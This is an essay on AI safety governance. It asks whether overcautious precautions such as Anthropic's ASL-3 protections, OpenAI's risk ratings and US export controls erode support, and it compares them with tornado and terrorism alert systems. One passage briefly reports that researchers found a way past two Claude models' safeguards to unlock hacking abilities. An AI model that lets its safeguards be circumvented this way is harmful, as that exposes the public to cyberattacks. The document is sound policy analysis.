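Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI approved safeguards before anyone had established that their models needed them. If such precautions wear out executives' support, these safeguards should have weakened over time.

| Safeguard | Starting point | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, including security for weights | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Kept in February 2026; in July 2026 Anthropic promised to maintain or improve them |
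| Anthropic's pledge of stronger protections for more dangerous models | First version of its policy, September 2023 | Loosened in February 2026, when much of it became advice to the whole industry |
| OpenAI's safeguards for models it rates "High" for biological risk | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Extended to a version of GPT-5, and to all three GPT-5.6 models in 2026 |

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but it never reached that conclusion. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make and use weapons of mass destruction. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months of work, including a well-resourced randomised trial, had produced no compelling evidence that this risk was high, but Anthropic could not make a good case that it was low either. Anthropic (2026)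 noted that such studies take so long that stronger models come out before they finish. By the time anyone can say whether Opus 4 needed the protections, executives will care more about whether its successors do, so it is unlikely that anyone will ever officially call the precaution a false alarm.

Anthropic loosened the security standard once, on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Its report defined these as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. They would still need a second person's approval to reach the weights, but the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop a determined insider. One critic argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling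 on its Safety Commitments* that the company had changed its original commitments. A cry-wolf effect cannot explain the change, because the protections were not yet in force and no uneventful period could have worn out support for them. Karnofsky's explanation is that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

The change in February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic had appeared to promise that it would pause development unless it could keep risks acceptably low, although an escape clause allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy dropped the promise and turned some of the strongest requirements into recommendations for all developers. These included security at about RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Williams and Freund pointed out in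 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had kept all its existing protections and weakened only its commitments to future ones.

Anthropic gave several reasons, none of which depends on an earlier false alarm. It had put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost, but thought that higher levels might be impossible without help from governments and cooperation between companies. It also said that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. The news site Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

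Another of Anthropic's reasons does resemble the fable. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. But the tests were ambiguous, so Anthropic took the precaution itself but had what it called a "weak external case" for asking others to follow. Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic slowed down alone in these conditions, people would "mostly" see it as "crying wolf".

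Karnofsky's account is good evidence that fear of a cry-wolf effect can influence a company's decisions, because he led the rewriting. It is not evidence that the effect occurs, since Anthropic never carried out the slowdown and he was predicting how outsiders would react. In the threshold formula, he was assuming a high value for K, the credibility lost after a false alarm, which no one had measured. Competition may have mattered more, because Karnofsky believed that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

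Demanding precautions can also lead a company to raise too few alarms, because the more it has promised to do when it finds a danger, the more it loses by finding one. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, but did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements.

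A company can also lose credibility by retreating from a promise. Williams and Freund largely accepted Anthropic's reasons for the change, but reported that some people had less faith in its commitments afterward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not. Both complaints were that Anthropic had become less cautious than it had promised. Overcaution may still be partly to blame, because a company that promises more protection than it can sustain will eventually have to break its promise.

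OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can use websites and run commands on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model it treats this way until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The safeguards for ChatGPT agent included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review. Fortune (2025) reported that one OpenAI researcher said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them.

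OpenAI used almost the same words when it applied the precaution to GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the rating to all three new models, even the smallest and cheapest, for hacking as well as biology. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the next rating, "Critical", for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened its protections in response. By then OpenAI was acting on a finding that a model was dangerous rather than on uncertainty, and it already had a procedure to build on.

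Keeping a rating is easier than maintaining the protection behind it. Before GPT-5.6 came out, the non-profit SecureBio tested the largest of the three models on dangerous biological questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model refused 66% of them, while the best models refuse more than 90%. This result shows why the ratings alone are incomplete evidence of continuing support. It does not show that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards, because the test may have left out some that customers would face. OpenAI's measures are also only indirect evidence about security for weights, since they mostly stop customers from misusing a model and do little to stop a thief from copying it.

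At least one outside group trusted OpenAI more for acting without proof. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent an example for other developers. The initiative works to reduce biological threats, so it was always likely to approve.

Executives at both companies kept or extended the moderately expensive precautions, even though no visible attack had shown they were necessary. Anthropic gave up the promises that could have stopped its work. This fits the cost-loss rule better than a cry-wolf effect, which should have weakened support for the existing protections first. But most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reason to present their safeguards as successes.

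### Governments

The first American attempt to control exports of model weights lasted about four months. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule dealt mainly with advanced computer chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights. It aimed to keep such models away from rival states that could use them for weapons or hacking.

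The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries it put in a second tier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement.

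A new administration dropped the rule because it judged the burden to be greater than the benefit. Officials did not say that the danger of stolen weights had proved imaginary, and the rule could not have built up a record of false alarms because companies never had to follow it. Thirteen months later, the same officials imposed a much harsher restriction on a single company, so the episode had not made them unwilling to control AI models.

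On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable or Mythos. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, which would let people use the models' full hacking abilities to find unknown flaws and write attacks.

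On 26 June the department eased the order to let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but it did not change the rules for Fable 5. Four days later it withdrew all the controls. Lutnick said the decision followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion here means the models reaching people the controls were meant to exclude, such as foreign military intelligence services. Lutnick also said that officials had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

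The word "now" suggests Anthropic had reduced the risk, but neither statement explains how. Readers who assume Anthropic fixed the weakness will count the order as a precaution that worked, while those who assume nothing changed will think the government shut down a product used worldwide for no good reason. The reported bypass of the safeguards makes the second view harder to defend, though only officials and Anthropic know how serious it was.

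The clearest evidence on later support comes from OpenAI. It announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the controls on Fable were still in force. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the models only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The German broadcaster DW mentioned this request in its report on the end of the controls on Anthropic. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and wanted a repeatable process for future releases. By 9 July it was presenting the models for use worldwide.

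The government was still asking for precautions and a leading company still complied, which counts against a sudden loss of support. But OpenAI might have agreed without finding the danger any more believable, either out of fear, having just seen the government cut off a rival's best products, or because a two-week delay did it little harm. The government had also moved from an order to a request, perhaps because the trouble with Fable had made it more careful. But an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation of this kind, so the June dispute may have had nothing to do with the change.

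The order on Fable could weaken the legal basis for future controls. Mayer Brown's lawyers called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department treated customers' use of a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of software was generally not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked it. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority. If a court agreed in such a case, officials would find it harder to restrict the next model, even if judges and legislators believed that the model was dangerous. The January 2025 rule had covered the weights themselves, and the legal argument for treating a transfer of weights as an export is more familiar.

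The order may also have taught executives that warning about danger can backfire. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, argued that Anthropic had warned the public more than any other AI company and then had those warnings used against it. Unlike the boy in the fable, who suffered because nobody believed him, Anthropic lost two products for more than two weeks partly because officials took the danger seriously. A company that expects this treatment might describe its next model more reassuringly. There is no sign so far that Anthropic has done so, and it was still publicising dangerous findings in December.

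### Drained support or built capacity

The strongest argument that overcaution drains support applies even if nobody calls the precaution a false alarm. Suppose a company adopts SL4 or SL5 security for a model whose danger it cannot demonstrate. Its engineers lose time every day, and it falls behind other companies, which do not follow because they see no evidence of danger. Its executives then abandon the rules, perhaps just before a model that needs them arrives, and outsiders conclude that companies drop safety rules as soon as they become inconvenient. Karnofsky expected something like this from companies that had made pause commitments mainly to look good, and thought the collapse of those commitments would damage the credibility of "safety people generally". A dramatic measure can also draw effort away from duller ones. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic's focus on protecting weights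 had led it to neglect many small improvements that would have made it safer against a wide range of attacks.

The best evidence for the opposite view is what Anthropic could do in 2026 that it could not do before. Karnofsky believes that without something like its policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. That work required cooperation between engineers, customer staff and outside partners with different priorities. Limiting how fast data could leave the protected systems forced Anthropic to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. It also prepared the company to disconnect those systems from outside networks if necessary. A developer that waited for proof that Opus 4 was dangerous would still have lacked that proof nine months later, and would have had none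 of these measures in place.

Early precautions can also make later rules easier to pass. Karnofsky got the impression from policy discussions that politicians are much more willing to require what companies already do than something nobody has tried. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the laws mostly require companies to publish and follow plans, and do not require SL4 security or a pause.

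For moderately burdensome precautions, the argument from capacity is stronger, because Anthropic kept what it built. The argument that support fades is more convincing for measures that would stop or seriously slow a company's work, since Anthropic retreated from those. Even then, the evidence suggests that it retreated because of the burden of the next step and the behaviour of competitors, rather than disappointment with the last precaution. Anthropic may also be a poor guide to other companies. It has long presented itself as unusually concerned with safety, so the people who chose to work there may tolerate more than employees elsewhere would.

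The cry-wolf argument depends mainly on people becoming less willing to support precautions after they learn that an earlier one was unnecessary, but this has not been tested among engineers, executives or officials. Anthropic never announced that Opus 4 had not needed its extra security, and the two export controls ended without officials saying that the danger had been false. A test would have to follow the same people as they learn that one burdensome precaution was unnecessary and then decide whether to accept another.

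## Ways to stay cautious without losing credibility

Developers have to choose their precautions before anyone runs such a test. Weather forecasters and counter-terrorism officials have faced a similar choice for decades, and some of what they tried could be adapted to AI models.

### Warning less often

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the warning threshold. American tornado forecasters did this abruptly in 2012, after one of the country's deadliest tornado seasons. The National Weather Service had found that frequent sirens had made many residents of Joplin, Missouri, complacent before a tornado devastated the city in 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

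*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) measured what happened next. The false alarm ratios in the table come from The Christian Science Monitor.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning before they formed | 70% (2011) | About 50% (2013 to 2016) |
| Average notice for those tornadoes | 18.8 minutes (1986 to 2011) | 15.6 minutes (2012 to 2016) |
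| False alarm ratio | 73% (2011) | 70% (2015) |

Forecasters were asking for more evidence before they warned, but their ability to tell dangerous storms from harmless ones had not changed. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which nobody was pressing them to cut, hardly changed in 2012. Forecasters also shortened the usual length of a tornado warning from 45 minutes to 30, which explains part of the drop in detection and advance notice.

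Brooks and Correia used a simple model to separate the threshold from skill. Each storm gives the forecaster some amount of evidence, and storms that produce tornadoes tend to give more of it. The two groups overlap, so any threshold lets through some harmless storms and rejects some dangerous ones. Skill is the distance between the groups' averages. The next table applies the model to 1,000 storms, of which 100 produce tornadoes, with illustrative values for skill and threshold:

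| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 69 | 31 | 218 | 76% |
| Higher threshold, same skill | 50 | 50 | 104 | 67% |
| Same number of hits, better skill | 69 | 31 | 143 | 67% |

The higher threshold and better skill reduce the false alarm ratio by the same amount, but the higher threshold adds 19 misses and better skill adds none. Forecasters improved their skill in the early 1990s, probably because of new radar.

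The higher threshold was a poor choice if its purpose was to get more people to shelter. Suppose 60% of people shelter when warned. The larger of Trainor and colleagues' coefficients implies that a three-point fall in the false alarm ratio would raise that to about 63%. But with warnings for only 50% of tornadoes instead of 70%, the share of people in a tornado's path who had sheltered in advance would fall from 42% to about 32%.

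The change probably did less harm than that suggests. Most of the extra misses were tornadoes in the two weakest categories, which rarely kill anyone. An earlier study that Brooks and Correia cite also found that warning people more than about 15 minutes ahead prevents few additional deaths.

If a developer raised its threshold for securing AI models and stopped protecting those with a 10% to 30% chance of being dangerous, perhaps one in five of the newly unprotected models would be dangerous. Missed dangers can also reduce trust, as Ripberger and colleagues found for tornadoes. Better tests of what a model can do would avoid this trade-off between false alarms and misses, but they are slow. After nine months of work on biological risk, Anthropic still had no clear answer.

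### Stating the odds

A source can keep its warning threshold and tell people how likely the danger is. In the road-salting experiment, showing students the probability improved their trust and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, tested five forecast formats with 489 students and 40 simulated storms. Students saw either the official terms "watch" and "warning", a colour, a percentage, a range of percentages, or a colour with a range. Each storm came with seven forecasts as it approached the student's imaginary home. Students lost roughly 300 to 450 points for sheltering and 1,500 for failing to shelter from a tornado that hit.

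| | Watch or warning | Colour | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate when the true chance was 25% to 40% | 34 points | 42 points | 18 points |
| Trust after seeing the outcome (0 to 100) | Between the other two | 43 | 50 |
| Storms for which students sheltered | 37% | 36% | 26% |

Students who saw colours also confused how likely a tornado was with how bad it would be. Everyone had been told that all the storms were equally strong, but these students' severity ratings rose and fell closely with their likelihood ratings. Adding a range of percentages to the colour reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it. A range on its own worked about as well as a single percentage, so a source that is unsure of its estimate can give a range without confusing people.

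The gain in trust was modest. People trusted percentages more than colours, but the advantage of percentages over the official terms was small enough to be due to chance. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) found a clearer benefit in two experiments, where people trusted warnings with probabilities more than the plain outline of the warned area that the Weather Service uses now. Colour again caused misunderstandings.

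Percentages can still discourage action on a small risk, as they did in the road-salting experiment. Gulacsik's students made slightly better decisions with percentages, partly because they sheltered less often. In *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*, some people saw the probabilities and others saw only a plain outline of the warned area. When that area included places with only a 10% chance of a tornado, those who saw the probabilities made fewer correct decisions at low probabilities and more at high ones, and did no better overall. When the boundary was at about 30%, they did better. According to PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people who had lived through tornadoes said in interviews that they would not shelter at 10%, but would look for more information and pass it on.

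AI companies mostly use labels, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical". Readers could misread these labels the way the students misread colours, taking "Critical" to mean that a disaster is likely when it describes what the model can do. A percentage would help only if the company also specified the event and the time period. Even then, outsiders could not tell from one or two models whether the company's percentages were accurate.

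### Levels and end dates

The United States introduced colour-coded terrorism alerts in March 2002, with five levels from green (low) to red (severe). The American Psychological Association soon objected that people interpret words like "high" differently and that each level combined the probability of an attack with its consequences.

The US color-coded terrorism alert began at yellow, the middle level, and never dropped below it. The Department of Homeland Security published a list of every change. Officials raised the level to orange for all or part of the country seven times between September 2002 and July 2005, and lowered it again after 10 to 101 days. When they lowered it, they usually said that a dangerous date had passed or the intelligence had changed. In November 2004, when they ended a long alert for banks in New York and Washington, they said permanent protection was now in place.

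The eighth alert began in August 2006, when officials raised the terrorism threat level to orange for all commercial flights. They kept it there until they replaced the system in 2011. The Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level* cites estimates that each national orange alert cost the federal government $1 billion a week.

In *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen argued that the system failed because its designers assumed the public would trust it and included no way to regain trust. As confidence fell, journalists took the alerts less seriously, which reduced confidence further. False alarms were only part of the problem. In an August 2004 survey, 38% of likely voters thought officials might be using the alerts for political reasons. Anthropic met a similar suspicion about its motives over Mythos.

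In 2009 a government task force reported indifference to the alert system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. According to its summary, published by Security Debrief, the alerts had worked reasonably well for police forces, local governments and businesses, which used them to plan protective measures, but badly for the public, who seldom learned what the threat was or what to do about it. This matters for AI companies because an organisation can run an alert system that is useful internally but that outsiders do not take seriously.

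The task force thought the main flaw was that the alert level went up more easily than it came down. It recommended that the level return to normal automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher. It also wanted officials to tell the public afterwards what had happened to each threat. William Webster, who co-chaired the task force, said those who wanted to keep an alert should bear the burden of justifying it, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009).

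The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, adopted much of this. Napolitano (2011), in *The New National Terrorism Advisory System*, promised alerts about specific threats, with advice on what to do and an end date that officials could extend if they had new information. The U.S. Air Force's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS) Alerts* explains that the end dates were meant to avoid a constant alert or a blanket warning. One reader commented under Napolitano's announcement that the country would still be stuck on the second-highest level, now out of two instead of five.

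The case for end dates is sensible, but it is based on the task force's judgement, not on any measured recovery in trust. End dates also suit some threats better than others. A plot timed for a holiday becomes less likely once the holiday is over, but model weights are equally useful to a thief at any time of year.

Shapiro and Cohen proposed a different remedy, based on research showing that people follow an authority more readily when they think its procedures are fair. They wanted the federal government to agree in advance with states and companies on what each would do at every alert level. The alert system's designers had hoped for something similar and gave agencies a year to work out their own measures, but the agencies never did. An AI company could reach such an agreement more easily because its engineers and security staff work for the same employer.

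### Explaining afterwards

The evidence that an explanation restores trust is mixed. Breznitz found that telling volunteers why he had cancelled a shock did not help. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot that had been cooperating with people refused to help them. Trust fell by about as much whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it then recovered better among people who had heard one. The experiment ended too soon to show whether trust would eventually have recovered as well among the others.

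Apologies may also help. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, civilians' average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after a drone gave them wrong advice, and later recovered to 3.29. Trust averaged 3.71 for a drone that apologised and 3.26 for one that did not, but those averages include ratings from before the mistake, so they do not isolate the effect of the apology. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports mixed results from research on such repairs.

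Showing people the decision from the point of view of those who issue warnings might help more. *VigiFlood* (2020) describes a game about issuing flood alerts. The share of players who said they would always stay vigilant after a false alert rose from 59% before the game to 68% after it. The percentages fit a sample of 34, which would mean only three more people gave that answer. Players also answered right after the game, when they could probably guess what its designers hoped for.

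Officials can also use the follow-up message to tell people that they were right to act on a warning, even though it proved false. In May 2020 a technical error sent a false earthquake alert to residents of Ridgecrest, California (Nolan, 2023, *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm*). The cancellation message ended "If you protected yourself, well done" (Insurance Journal, 2023).

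Explaining a false alarm has drawbacks for a security team. A full account of why the team suspected an attack could teach the attacker how to avoid detection next time. A company that always has a good explanation may also start to seem unwilling to admit mistakes.

### Outside confirmation

There is less direct evidence on independent checks. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* reports interviews about software that would use data from a patient's phone to warn of a relapse. Patients who expected a clinician to check each alert and talk to them tended not to see false alerts as much of a problem. However, they were describing how they expected to feel, and a clinician they know is very different from an auditor they have never met.

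The British agency's confirmation of the December cryptography finding is a closer parallel for AI companies. An outside evaluator can also prevent some false alarms by disagreeing before the company acts.

An evaluator's confirmation is less credible if the evaluator depends on the company for money or access. Outside testing also carries a security risk, because spies could target anyone who handles the model's weights. A company could reduce that risk by letting evaluators test the model on company premises without giving them a copy.

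### A developer that is 10% sure

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could help a small group shut down a regional power grid. A model that could do this needs top-level security, roughly RAND's SL5. The developer has already built the secure facility and only has to decide whether to use it.

The 10% is the chance that the model is dangerous. The chance of harm is lower, because somebody also has to steal the model and use it. Suppose that, if the model were dangerous, there would be a 10% chance of somebody stealing it and using it in an attack in the next six months under ordinary security. The chance of an attack is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the attack would cost society $10 billion, six months of security that prevented it would be worth up to $100 million. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, it would save money only if the security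 cost less than $10 million.

Customers and the public do not have to do anything about the precaution, so a short announcement is enough:

> We are moving this model to our highest level of security. We think there is about a 10% chance that it could help a small group shut down a regional power grid. Our estimates range from 5% to 20%, so it probably cannot do this. We are acting now because we could never recover a stolen copy. Customers can use the model as before, and the new rules apply only to our staff. An outside evaluator has seen our test results and is publishing its own estimate today. On 1 June we will publish new results and say which rules we are ending and which we are keeping.

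Saying "it probably cannot do this" helps by making the announcement less dramatic. If tests later show that the model is harmless, the company will have already said this was likely. A headline writer may still choose "too dangerous", as happened with GPT-2, but the company can point to what it wrote.

A customer might reasonably ask why a model that might help attack a power grid is still on sale. The announcement is credible only if the developer has safeguards that stop customers from using the model this way, leaving theft as the main danger. Without those safeguards, the developer should also restrict access and say that it is doing so.

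The company should take many of its precautions without announcing them publicly. It could cut the number of people with access and slow the flow of data out of its systems as soon as the first worrying result appeared, well before it reached a figure of 10%. People with tornado experience said they would take similar intermediate steps. The company should give the details of its controls to the evaluator and the relevant government agency, but not to the public. It should explain more to its staff than to the public, since they have to work under the rules, and it should already have agreed with them what top-level security would involve.

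The company could also give the evaluator a dated record of every estimate it makes of the chance that a model is dangerous, including estimates for models it decided not to protect. After ten or twenty models, the evaluator could check whether about one in ten of those rated at 10% had turned out to be dangerous. A record of announced precautions alone would not allow a fair check, because it would leave out any dangerous models the company had decided not to protect.

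The review in June should depend on new tests, because six months without an attack is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Even under ordinary security, a dangerous model would have had only a 10% chance of causing an attack in that time. Seeing no attack would therefore lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 9%, and the extra security should make the drop even smaller. A good test would give much stronger evidence. Suppose it flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it does not flag this model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1%. If it does flag it, the chance rises to 50%, and the company should keep the extra security and reconsider selling the model at all.

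The company should have to publish a decision on top-level security by the review date, even if the decision is that it needs more time. The security should not expire automatically the way a terrorism alert does, because tests can run late and the protection would then lapse without any new evidence.

If the model passes, the company could report the downgrade like this:

> In December we thought there was about a 10% chance that this model could help shut down a power grid. After new tests we put it at about 1%, and the outside evaluator agrees. From today staff no longer have to work on the model inside the secure building, but two people must still approve any access to the weights. The extra rules took about 9,000 hours of staff time. If our estimates are right, we will relax nine in ten precautions like this one after further tests.

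This makes clear that the feared danger was probably absent and gives the cost, so readers can judge whether the precaution was worthwhile. If one of the rules had proved useless even against a real thief, the report should include that too.

### Commercial pressure to downgrade

When precautions are easy to downgrade, executives have regular opportunities to drop security they find expensive. Terrorism officials had the opposite incentive, since nobody wanted to be blamed for lowering an alert just before an attack, so it made sense for their alerts to return to normal automatically. A company with impatient investors can always find a reason why the latest tests are good enough, so it may need a rule that makes precautions harder to drop. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before launching Claude Opus 4, and the timing invites the suspicion that it did so for commercial reasons,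 whatever the actual reason.

But making downgrades difficult shifts the pressure to the decision to upgrade, because executives will be reluctant to adopt top-level security at a 10% chance of danger if they expect to be stuck with it for years. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic. If the company can downgrade within six months, it has less reason to argue that the chance of danger is only 2%.

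The company can keep the procedure for a downgrade simple while still requiring strong evidence. Before the tests begin, it should write down which results would justify a downgrade and give a copy to the evaluator. Someone whose pay does not depend on sales should make the decision, and the company should publish any disagreement with the evaluator. It could also bar downgrades in the month before a major launch, when the pressure is greatest.

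These rules would make a bad downgrade more visible, but they would not prevent one. Unless a contract or law prevents it, a company that writes its own rules can rewrite them, and it can replace an evaluator who keeps disagreeing. That risk is probably worth accepting for a precaution at 10%, since the company would otherwise likely never adopt the protection. For a model that tests have already shown to be dangerous, the company should not be able to downgrade without an outsider's consent.
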